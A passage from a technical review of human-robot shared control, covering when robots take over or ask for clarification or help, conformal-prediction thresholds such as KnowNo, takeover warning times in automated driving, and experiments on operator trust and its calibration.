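Most participants in the Birmingham experiments were male students in their early twenties who played video games. Each person tried several rules, so differences in skill between people matter less. The finding that a program with poor information provokes conflict therefore probably holds for other people, though the rates of conflict may not. A trained rescue operator might ignore a takeover that irritates a student, or might resist it harder because she knows what she is looking for. Panagopoulos and colleagues want to repeat the work with experts.

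Simulators let researchers give every participant the same sensor noise at the same spot, and they reproduced the conflicts well. They are less informative about how much risk people accept, because a collision in a simulated maze damages nothing. An operator might give an unreliable robot much less freedom if it were carrying something fragile past a colleague.

The navigation software in these studies is also several years old, and a current robot would probably get stuck less often. That would reduce the number of justified takeovers but wouldn't prevent the unjustified ones, which came from a lack of information about what the operator wanted.

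These experiments differ from the five-state machine mainly in the number of states. With two modes, doubt about the current driver can only lead to a swap to the other. The five-state machine can also trigger a question or a stop. The two systems also respond to deviation in opposite ways. The Birmingham program treats a departure from the planned route as a reason to take over, whereas in the five-state machine, steering away from the predicted bottle weakens the prediction and ends the robot's help. Ending help should produce fewer conflicts than taking over, but the experiments can't confirm it.

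The experiments also can't show how much confusion the extra states cause, because they measured mode changes and collisions but not whether people knew which mode was active. With two modes, a participant can only mistake the current mode for the other one, and a single press usually corrects the error. With five states and a permission setting, she has more lamps to remember and more ways to misread them.

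A direct trial could use the Birmingham search task, in which operators both explore and turn away to sketch. One group would use mixed-initiative switching, another a plain button, and a third the five-state machine's permission setting. The researchers would need to measure the robot's idle time as well as count conflicts, because a rule that never lets the software take over would produce no conflicts, however long the robot stood idle.

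## Experiments on robots that ask before acting

The Birmingham software could take over or do nothing, but it couldn't ask the operator whether she was reading a sign or had turned away. Since 2023, researchers have tested several rules for when a robot should ask a person such a question.

### What makes clarification a state

Clarification is a separate state because the robot suspends the task, can wait safely, and uses the answer to choose the next state. An arm that kept moving towards the left bottle while asking "Left or right?" would partly commit to the left one before the person answered.

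*CollabVLA* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, the model outputs a short series of movements and a yes/no flag for whether to ask a person. The flag can trigger a question, but the designer still has to specify what holds the arm still, for how long, and what happens to the movements that came with the flag, and can do so in a transition table.

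Robots ask people for different things, and the answers lead to different states:

- Asking what is meant: someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls. The answer picks a goal, and the robot carries on.
- Asking for permission: the robot has a plan and needs approval. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, let an operator check and change the order in which two arms will dismantle a car battery before either arm moves. This resembles authorisation in Shekhar and colleagues' framework.
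- Asking for help: the robot has failed or can't do the task. The answer is often an action, so control has to pass to a person who is ready for it.

Clarification in the five-state machine covers only the first kind. If the gripper can't fit around the right-hand bottle, asking "Left or right?" doesn't solve the problem.

### Thresholds and the value of an answer

The simplest trigger is an uncertainty threshold, such as asking whenever confidence in the best option falls below 0.6. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses entropy instead:

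H = −Σ p log p

H measures the robot's uncertainty about the person's goal. It is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. The robot compares H with a penalty for interrupting, then picks the question that should reduce H most. With two bottles and two jars, all equally likely, H is 2 bits. Asking "Bottle or jar?" always leaves two candidates, which reduces H to 1 bit. Asking "The left bottle?" leaves three candidates if the answer is no, which happens three times in four, so H falls to 1.19 bits on average.

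Entropy takes no account of what a mistake would cost. If both bottles hold water, the robot may as well guess, but not if one holds bleach. *Value of Information* (2026), which deals with dialogue software, includes the stakes by defining the net value of a question as

expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of asking

The software asks only if the result is positive.

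Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply this reasoning to a robot that has just failed at a task. It can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the correct repair afterwards, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected costs are:

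- acting: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7.0
- asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 7.0 + 0.05 × 11 = 5.4

The robot should ask before acting if its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. At 80%, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8, so it should act. Doubling the cost of a question lowers the break-even point to 24%, and if a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that read images and text on simulated failures, and found that the models' stated confidence did not predict whether their diagnoses were right. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the prompt reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also asked about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on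 the model's measured accuracy for each type of failure. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better, but a designer would have to measure that too.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the confidence threshold from past cases and doesn't require the software's confidence to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that plan with a large language model. In the paper's method, KnowNo, the language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence. KnowNo keeps every option that passes the threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one does, it asks a person to choose.

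Suppose the arm on the table has three options: the left bottle, the right bottle and a jar. The designer wants to keep the correct option at least 80% of the time and has 19 past requests with known answers.

1. For each past request, subtract the confidence that the software gave the right option from 1.
2. Sort the 19 results from lowest to highest and take the 16th, because (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. Suppose it is 0.75.
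3. For a new request, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

| Request | Left bottle | Right bottle | Jar | Options kept | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Left and right | Asks |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Left | Fetches the left bottle |

The guarantee is

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the accepted error rate, here 0.2. This probability is an average over random sets of past requests and over new requests from the same source. It is not a promise about the second request, or even about all the requests on which the arm doesn't ask. Suppose the arm asks in 60 of 100 cases and the right option is among those kept every time. It could then fetch the wrong object in 20 of the other 40 cases, and the guarantee would still hold. An operator who hears no question can't conclude that the arm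 is at least 80% likely to be right.

Ren and colleagues strengthen the guarantee in two ways. With 400 past examples, they adjust the cut-off so that there is a 99% chance that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each past task by the lowest confidence given to any of its correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

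Extending this to a guarantee about completed tasks requires also assuming that the person answers correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the language model's description of the scene includes the relevant objects.

### KnowNo on two robots

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. In another, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. Some of its instructions were ambiguous, and a few could lead to dangerous actions, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

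| | Sorting food (50 trials) | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Task completed without ever asking | 38% | 51% |
| How often the robot asked | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |

Asking nearly doubled the arm's success rate. But the arm asked at least one question in almost every trial, and about 1.7 questions per trial if each of the three items took one step. With that many questions, a person might find it quicker to sort the food herself.

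In the kitchen, the robot had the correct plan in 87% of trials but finished the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail at grasping or carrying.

A simpler method, which keeps adding options until their combined confidence passes a limit, needed help more often for the same planning success, in 72% of steps when sorting and 81% of trials in the kitchen. Using a weaker language model also increased the need for help. In a test of kitchen planning without the robot, GPT-3.5 met the target but needed help in 86% of cases. Language models have improved much since 2023, so a current planner would probably need help less often to meet the same target.

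### Separating an unclear request from an inability

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend the method to cover what the robot can physically do. Its control software proposes ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and picks the one that matches the instruction, or "none of the above". After conformal calibration there are three main outcomes:

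- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks what the user meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct a movement with a hand controller, and learns from the correction.

The tests used a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. When instructions were ambiguous, clarification raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration. Each task had 20 ambiguous trials, so that is only about three more successes.

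The next table gives the average share of each run in which a person had to intervene.

| Who or what triggers the intervention | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated choice between acting, asking and getting help | 6% | 5% |
| A person who watches and steps in | 10% | 6% |
| Disagreement between several copies of the control software | 16% | 26% |

Disagreement is a poor trigger because there are many good ways to pick up a cup, and the copies may favour different ones. The figures in the first row are low partly because Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken or written question as a single control step, however long the person took to answer. The figures are therefore a weak measure of how tiring the questions were.

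Training can also remove a robot's ability to ask. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single system that asks clarifying questions in dialogue and controls an arm. Training the system to move the arm erased its ability to hold a dialogue, so the researchers had to train it in two stages to keep both abilities. The resulting system outperformed existing methods on 11 real-world tasks. Designers who retrain such a system should check that it still asks questions.

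### Confidently wrong

None of these triggers works if the robot makes a mistake with high confidence. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied this problem in *INSIGHT*, using a vision-language-action model controlling an arm in a toy kitchen. They compared a conformal threshold on the model's entropy with a small neural network trained on steps that an expert had marked as needing help. The network tracks how the uncertainty changes during a movement.

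| | Conformal threshold | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a help request, in failed runs | 11.8% | 47.2% |
| Steps with a help request, in successful runs | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Needless requests per successful run | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The network requested help four times as often when the arm was failing, but it also made one extra needless request in every four successful runs. An expert has to label the training steps, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective.

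Conformal thresholds can limit different kinds of mistakes. KnowNo limits how often the right option is missing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its threshold on successful runs and limits how often the software wrongly flags such a run as a failure. That guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

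Confidence may also be least reliable on the tasks where the robot most needs help. In 151 runs on a physical arm, *VLAConf* (2026) found that its confidence measure was informative overall, but the measure's errors were largest for folding a towel. The arm folded the towel in only 24 of 48 attempts, compared with 48 of 50 for putting a cup on a table.

### Asking for help after a failure

A robot can also try to recover by itself before it calls anyone. In 2012, Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski, in *Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy*, described a system that learns how often each action has recently failed and uses this rate to decide when to involve a person:

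- For an action that seldom fails, the robot restores the conditions the action needs, such as an empty gripper, and tries again. If it can't, it returns to an earlier step.
- For an action with a moderate failure rate, it makes one such attempt and calls a person if the action fails again.
- For an action that often fails, it calls a person immediately.

The person can outline an object on the screen, steer the arm, or move the program to any other step.

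| Task | Runs | Robot recovered alone | Robot called a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object on a table | 150 | 39 | 6 |
| Fetching a drink from a refrigerator | 100 | 46 | 9 |

Sankaran and colleagues report that human intervention fell from 26% to 4% of runs in the first task and from 46% to 9% in the second. The starting figures count only the failures that the robot fixed alone. If every failure would otherwise have needed a person, the starting figures should be 30% and 55%, so the improvement is slightly larger than reported. The improvement is still an estimate, because they did no runs without the recovery system.

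The first task took 20 hours, so the robot called someone about once every three hours and twenty minutes. That is far less demanding than KnowNo, which asked a question in nearly every trial. But the tasks had no ambiguous instructions, and the system assumes the robot notices every failure. Like Flip-Team's rule, the rule for calling someone depends on a number the operator can't see, so the robot might retry after dropping a bottle one day and call someone after the same failure the next.

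The success of a robot's help request depends on who answers it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), experts and novices responded to the same requests. The experts' odds of success were 2.1 times the novices', and their average workload score was 37.7, compared with 47.4. In both groups, people who found a request clearer also reported a lower workload.

### Question fatigue

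Too many clarifying questions may tire the operator. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) measured part of this burden. Thirty people each walked to a series of workstations while remembering ten words, and a robot asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen. Over 450 trials, the questions made their recall only slightly worse, but participants found the robot significantly less helpful when it asked.

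Some of this may be due to the design of the experiment. A hidden person controlled the robot, which brought the right pen whatever the participant replied, so the questions had no benefit. The trial without questions always came first, too. Still, the result suggests that people can resent questions that hardly slow them down, and an annoyed operator may switch the help off.

Many questions are also unnecessary. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot controller that consults a larger AI model instead of a person. In one set of tasks, it called the larger model in 38% of runs. When researchers made it continue without help from the point where it had called, it succeeded 95.8% of the time. Needless calls to another program do little harm, but a person would soon stop taking them seriously.

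*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a stopping rule that limits how many questions a robot asks while learning a person's preferences. The robot stops when the burden of the best remaining question would outweigh the value of the information. That burden can rise with the number of similar questions the person has already seen.

When a robot can ask only a fixed number of questions, its success depends partly on when it asks them. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot that asked when its uncertainty passed a calibrated threshold reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. When it asked equally often but at random, its average success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower.

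A robot that has reached its limit on questions can still be uncertain, and it then has to guess, stop or hand over control. If it guesses, KnowNo's guarantee no longer applies. The designer can instead lower the target success rate, which at least makes the trade-off between reliability and fewer questions explicit.

It is hard to say which system burdens people least because the studies measure burden differently. KnowNo's results count the steps and trials in which the robot asks a question, Yuan and colleagues count time spent intervening, and Karli and colleagues count triggers, whether or not anyone responds. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly found widely varying methods and measures across 86 studies of robots that use language models, and they describe the research as largely exploratory.

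### When no answer comes

The person may not answer at all. Ren and colleagues assume that she always answers faithfully, and Pathak and Krishna's simulated person always replies, if sometimes uselessly. Their cost model can show what silence would do. Suppose half of all questions bring no useful reply, 45% bring a right answer and 5% a wrong one. For the robot that is right 40% of the time, asking then costs

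3 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.0 + 0.05 × 11 = 7.5

which is more than the 7.0 for acting alone. A robot that has often waited in vain should therefore ask less, or ask someone else.

The usual safeguard against waiting indefinitely is a timeout that leads to a safe state, like the 10 s limit in the five-state machine. The best evidence for it comes from the Electric Elves office assistants, which did badly both when they waited indefinitely and when they decided alone after a timeout. This favours a timeout that leaves the decision open, though a late decision about a meeting is much less serious than an arm left holding a heavy object. None of these robot experiments varied the timeout, so they don't show whether 10 s is better than 5 s or 30 s.

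### When waiting is unsafe

A robot may also need to ask a question when it can't safely wait for the answer, for example when a bottle starts to slip during a lift. Designers can reduce this problem by having the robot ask earlier. KnowNo asks before each step, and Yuan and colleagues' arm predicts the results of its movements before making them. In failed runs in the toy kitchen, the first request for help came after 5.6 steps on average with Karli and colleagues' trained network, compared with 6.9 with the conformal threshold. This is a small gain in runs of about 15 steps, but one step may be enough for the robot to ask before the gripper closes.

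How early a robot can ask depends on when evidence of the problem appears. Pathak and Krishna trained image classifiers to identify the causes of simulated failures from a single picture taken before the robot moved. When the robot couldn't find an object, the classifier named the cause correctly 91% of the time, because the picture already showed that the object was hidden or the room was dark. When the object slipped out of the gripper, the classifier did no better than chance, because grip force, weight and friction can't be seen. The robot's force sensors identified the cause 99% of the time, but only after contact.

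Asking earlier would therefore help with a missing bottle but not with a slipping one. When the bottle is slipping, the robot first needs a reflex that makes the situation safe, such as lowering the bottle to the table, and it should check its force sensors before it interrupts anyone. Before clarification, the five-state machine would need a short safety override that can lower the arm as well as brake it.

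*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) explores robots that estimate when a person can be interrupted and delay their requests until then. Waiting suits a robot standing beside a table, but one holding something heavy may have to interrupt the person at a bad time.

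## Experiments on warning time, predictability and operator trust

A robot that asks for help or gives back control has to get the attention of a person who may be busy with something else. Explicit authority states should make these moments predictable. Designers often hope that this predictability will increase operators' trust in the robot, and that more trust will make handovers safer. Experiments support some parts of this argument much better than others.

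### Foreseeing a change, trusting the robot and trusting it correctly

The argument contains three separate claims:

- Operators can foresee changes of control.
- They trust the system more as a result.
- They trust it as much as it deserves.

Only the last claim bears directly on safety. An operator who has learnt the five-state machine's table may know exactly when the lamp will turn blue, but the arm can still head for the wrong bottle. If predictability makes her trust the arm more, that is an improvement only if she trusted it too little before, because an operator who already trusted it too much will watch it even less.

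Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. Suppose the arm picks the right bottle 95% of the time on a clear table and 60% of the time on a cluttered one. If half the tables are cluttered, an operator who expects 78% everywhere is right on average, but she supervises too closely on clear tables and not closely enough on cluttered ones.

### How researchers measure trust

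Many studies use John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from their behavior.

Questionnaires are the simplest way to measure trust. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, gave 51 people a standard 14-question scale before each session of a simulated search for survivors. One score per session can miss a drop in trust if trust recovers before the next questionnaire. Moment-by-moment ratings can detect the drop, but Williams and colleagues warn that frequent questions disrupt the task. They suggest taking a new reading only when trust has changed by more than a set amount.

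Researchers can also measure reliance, which is whether people let the robot do the work. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on the robot or a coin toss. Participants who think the robot will succeed more than half the time should bet on it, and a wrong belief costs them money.

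Reliance depends on more than trust. An operator with no free hand may let a robot drive even though she distrusts it. None of these methods measures how well trust is calibrated unless the researchers also compare the result with how often the robot succeeds.

### Five seconds' warning or seven

Most experiments on handover come from automated driving. In conditional automation, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but she must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches something it can't handle, such as an obstacle in its lane.

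*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared takeover time budgets of 5 and 7 s in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver did a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told drivers that the system was flawless and they didn't need to monitor it. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash, and the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Other participants drove the same route manually, with no warning tone.

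| | 5 s warning | 7 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| First deliberate braking, on average | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, on average | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, average across drivers | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| The same for manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with less warning reacted sooner. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), gives average takeover times in this experiment of 2.10 s with the shorter warning and 2.89 s with the longer one. Drivers therefore spent about 0.8 s of the two extra seconds deciding what to do, which left them 1.2 s more to do it.

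Gold and colleagues conclude that a shorter warning produces faster but generally worse reactions. In the group given 5 s of warning, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But the difference in acceleration between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.42), and in both groups only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

The difference from manual driving is clearer. Drivers who had been using the automation braked and swerved with more than twice the acceleration of manual drivers, even with 7 s of warning. The manual groups had only 5 and 8 people in the analysis, but the result suggests that two more seconds of warning don't make up for having been disengaged from driving.

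### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the mirror

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average take-over time was 2.72 s, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 s, so drivers had no reason to hurry.

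Those figures cover the time until the driver first brakes, presses a button or turns the wheel. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that the analysis covered the speed of takeovers, not their quality. They add that averages hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which 26 drivers, with no emergency ahead, took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control. A system designed around the average would give some of them too little time.

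Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured physical control and awareness separately. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 used a simulator. Some drove manually, some monitored the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. The table gives the time by which 90% of highly distracted drivers had completed each step.

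| Step after the request | Time |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

A driver who reacts slowly could therefore have sole control of the car for 4 to 8 s before checking what is behind her or how fast she is going. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 130 to 270 m in that time.

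Automation accounts for only part of the delay, because manual drivers in the same situations also take time to look at the mirror. The distracted drivers looked up to 5 s later than the manual drivers. A driver can also look at the mirror without taking in what she sees, so some people could need more than 15 s to regain understanding.

*When Context Dominates*, a 2026 study of takeover readiness, lists three things a driver must do to take over successfully: regain awareness of the situation, interpret the request and physically re-engage with the controls. The five-state machine's centred-stick rule checks only physical readiness. That is enough for an arm that waits for the operator to move the stick, but not for a car on a motorway, which can't wait for the driver.

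### How much warning is enough

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a time budget should be. They divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre itself. Across the studies where it could be calculated, takeover time averaged 2.65 s and the buffer 6.00 s, so drivers needed more than twice as long to complete the manoeuvre safely as to begin it.

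Liang and colleagues also propose an inverted-U relationship, in which outcomes improve as the warning gets longer, up to a point, and then slowly worsen. A driver who gets a request long before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Very long warnings may also make drivers complacent. They present the curve as a starting point for research and haven't measured its shape.

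The evidence for the rising half of the curve is much better than the evidence for the falling half. In eight of the 11 studies in the review's table, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Only one of the 11 tested budgets above 15 s. It covered 3 to 60 s and found 10 s acceptable. In another study in the review, elderly drivers preferred 45 s to 15 s. The average buffer of 6 s therefore depends partly on which budgets researchers happened to test, and the point at which a warning becomes too long is largely unknown.

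Because people differ so much, Liang and colleagues favour adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need and adds a suitable buffer. This could prevent some bad takeovers, but it makes the warning time less predictable. If the car gives a driver 8 s when it classifies her as attentive from camera images and 14 s when it doesn't, she can't learn how long she has. Telling her the budget would help, and Liang and colleagues recommend communicating it as an uncertain estimate.

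### Announcing and explaining a change

The way a system announces a change affects how fast people respond. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took control 1.41 s sooner when the request included a sound or a vibration than when it was only visual. This comparison rests on five or fewer experiments, but the effect is large and easy to explain, since a driver reading a tablet doesn't see a lamp on the dashboard. Drivers also took control 1.00 s sooner the second time than the first, which is a reason to let operators rehearse changes of control.

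We can't infer from faster responses whether announcements affect trust. Robot experiments have measured trust mainly after failures. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021), participants worked with a cooperative robot, and those whose robot failed trusted it significantly less than those whose robot succeeded. The robot had told participants very little about the failure. The researchers suggest that an explanation might have prevented the loss of trust, but they didn't test one, and their sample was small.

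Trust may recover without an explanation. Violette and colleagues found that participants rated the robot as reliable again after watching it succeed, even though it never apologised or explained itself. The participants only watched videos, so the robot's failure could not disrupt a task of their own.

Munjal Desai and colleagues ran two of the best-known experiments on trust in a robot that shares control. In the first, from 2012, operators could switch between fully autonomous and robot-assisted navigation while the robot's reliability changed. According to a summary in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), operators took longer to return to autonomy once reliability had improved than they had taken to leave it. For a while they did work the robot could have done well, so their reliance was poorly calibrated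 even though they had reacted sensibly to the failures.

In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues asked operators about their trust during the run. Early failures reduced trust, but a questionnaire at the end did not detect this effect. Displaying the robot's confidence changed when operators switched modes, and this change was independent of how much they trusted the robot. A good display can therefore improve how operators divide the work with the robot without making them trust it more.

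### Trust when the software can take over

In the Birmingham group's trust experiment, the robot could initiate changes of control, which makes it closer to the five-state machine. Chiou and colleagues had 20 students and staff guide a simulated robot to a victim and back, five times each. Ten used human-initiative switching and ten mixed-initiative switching. Every run again included sensor noise and mental rotation cards. An alarm, speech and a screen notice announced each switch.

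After each run, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. Two were about their trust in the robot, two about their trust in their own ability, and two about shared understanding (for example, "I accurately perceived the robot's intentions").

| Average score | Only the human may switch: first run | Fifth run | Either may switch: first run | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
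| Trust in own ability | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

All three scores rose significantly when either party could switch, and none rose significantly when only the human could. But the increases were similar. Trust in the robot rose by 0.3 points in one group and 0.2 in the other, and shared understanding by 0.65 and 0.45. Chiou and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in average trust or understanding over the five runs. With ten people in each group, one increase can easily be significant while a slightly smaller one is not, so the results are weak evidence for mixed initiative.

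In the mixed-initiative group, people who reported better shared understanding finished faster (correlation −0.72) and switched modes less often themselves (−0.66). Trust in the robot didn't correlate with either. This fits the idea that understanding the robot's intentions matters more than trusting it. The causation could also run the other way, since people whose runs went smoothly may conclude that they understood the robot well.

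The experiment also measured locus of control, a personality trait. People with an internal locus believe that their own actions mostly determine what happens to them, while people with an external locus attribute more to luck or other people. When only the human could switch, people with a more internal locus trusted the robot less (correlation −0.67), but the mixed-initiative group showed no such correlation. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people who feel solely responsible hesitate to hand over a task, and that a robot that takes the initiative seems more like a partner than a tool. That is possible, but they tested many correlations on groups of ten, so one or two could be due to chance. Nobody in the sample had a strongly external locus.

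We can't tell from these results whether the operators' trust was calibrated. A score of 4.9 out of 5 is very high for a robot whose scanner became unreliable in every run. The operators may have learnt exactly when to rely on it, or they may have trusted it too much. The questionnaire also doesn't separate trust in the robot's navigation from trust in its decisions about when to switch.

### A model of trust in delivery robots

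Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tried to estimate how trust changes from one task to the next. In an online hospital simulation, participants chose 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine autonomously or to steer it themselves, and did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75% of autonomous deliveries. The researchers analysed data from 16 people.

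In their model, a participant's trust is either high or low and has to be inferred from her choices. After each delivery, trust changes with a probability that depends on what happened. After a successful autonomous delivery, low trust became high with probability 0.21, and high trust always stayed high.

At that rate, a distrustful participant needs about three successes in a row for an even chance of regaining high trust, since 0.79³ is 0.49. In practice it takes longer, because with low trust she sends the robot alone only about half the time, and a quarter of those deliveries fail. Her chance of regaining high trust is therefore about 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.08 per delivery, or about one in 13.

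When the robot failed, it gave one of four kinds of message.

| Message after a failure | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation, with the remedy | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial of responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |

Of the four messages, a long explanation repaired trust best and a denial preserved it best. The exact ranking is uncertain because each message was tested on few failures. The 960 deliveries would have produced only about 240 failures even if participants had always sent the robot, or roughly 60 per message if all four were equally common. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials.

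The experiment illustrates why more trust isn't always better. Participants earned 50 points for a successful autonomous delivery, lost 100 for a failed one and earned 30 for a manual one. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half the value of a manual delivery. It would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual delivery. By score alone, participants with calibrated trust should have steered every delivery themselves, though they might reasonably have sent the robot to save effort, which wasn't scored. A message that restored their trust and led them to send the robot would have lowered their average score by 17.5 points per delivery, because it would not have made the robot more reliable.

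### Why the 0.86 doesn't show that manual control causes distrust

The model's most striking result is that when a participant with high trust chose to steer the robot herself during a delivery, her trust fell to low with probability 0.86. A designer might conclude that manual control makes operators distrust the robot, and therefore hide the reclaim button.

The figure doesn't support that conclusion because the model uses the same choices to work out who has high trust. When trust was high, participants sent the robot alone on every single-room delivery and 91% of multi-room deliveries, compared with 51% and 46% when trust was low. A manual choice is therefore strong evidence that trust was already low.

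Suppose high and low trust are equally likely before a delivery to several rooms, and the participant chooses manual control. The probability that her trust was high is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) = 0.14

It falls from 50% to 14% before she has steered the robot. For a delivery to a single room, it falls to zero.

Participants also chose when to take control. Someone who has begun to doubt the robot will probably steer this delivery and the next few. The model represents that pattern as a change from high to low trust after the first manual delivery, although the doubt came first and led the person to steer. Mangalindan and colleagues say that choosing manual control probably reflects low trust, but they also suggest that people generally found steering a negative experience. Their data can't separate these explanations.

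The estimate also rests on few cases. Participants with high trust almost never chose manual control. Even if everyone had trusted the robot throughout and every delivery had gone to several rooms, they would have chosen it only about 86 times.

The 0.21 is more reliable as a causal estimate, at least for people who chose to send the robot. The researchers set the chance of success at 75% for everyone, so a participant's trust in the robot could not affect whether a delivery succeeded. To test the effect of manual control, they would have to assign some manual deliveries at random and compare trust afterwards. They could measure trust directly with the 1 to 10 ratings they already collected after each delivery, which rose and fell with the model's estimates.

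### Testing predictability on its own

To test whether predictable transitions improve trust, researchers would have to vary how predictable the transitions are while keeping the robot's reliability constant. Otherwise, reliability is the more likely explanation for any difference in trust. A meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, which Chiou and colleagues cite, found that a robot's performance, including how often it fails, influences trust more than any other kind of factor.

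Of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of takeover times, five or fewer compared requests that drivers could anticipate with requests they couldn't. Drivers took over 0.54 s sooner on average when they could anticipate the request, because it came on a schedule or because traffic or weather gave a clue. The statistical test used can't produce a significant result with so few experiments. The comparison also measured takeover time, not trust.

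Researchers usually remove predictability on purpose. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment in Delft, each driver experienced nine takeovers. The request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 s after the automation started, so that drivers couldn't learn when to expect it. This is good practice in a study of warning time, but the study therefore can't show how predictability affects drivers. The robot experiments didn't vary predictability either. The Birmingham group announced every switch in the same way, and the delivery experiment varied only what the robot said after it failed.

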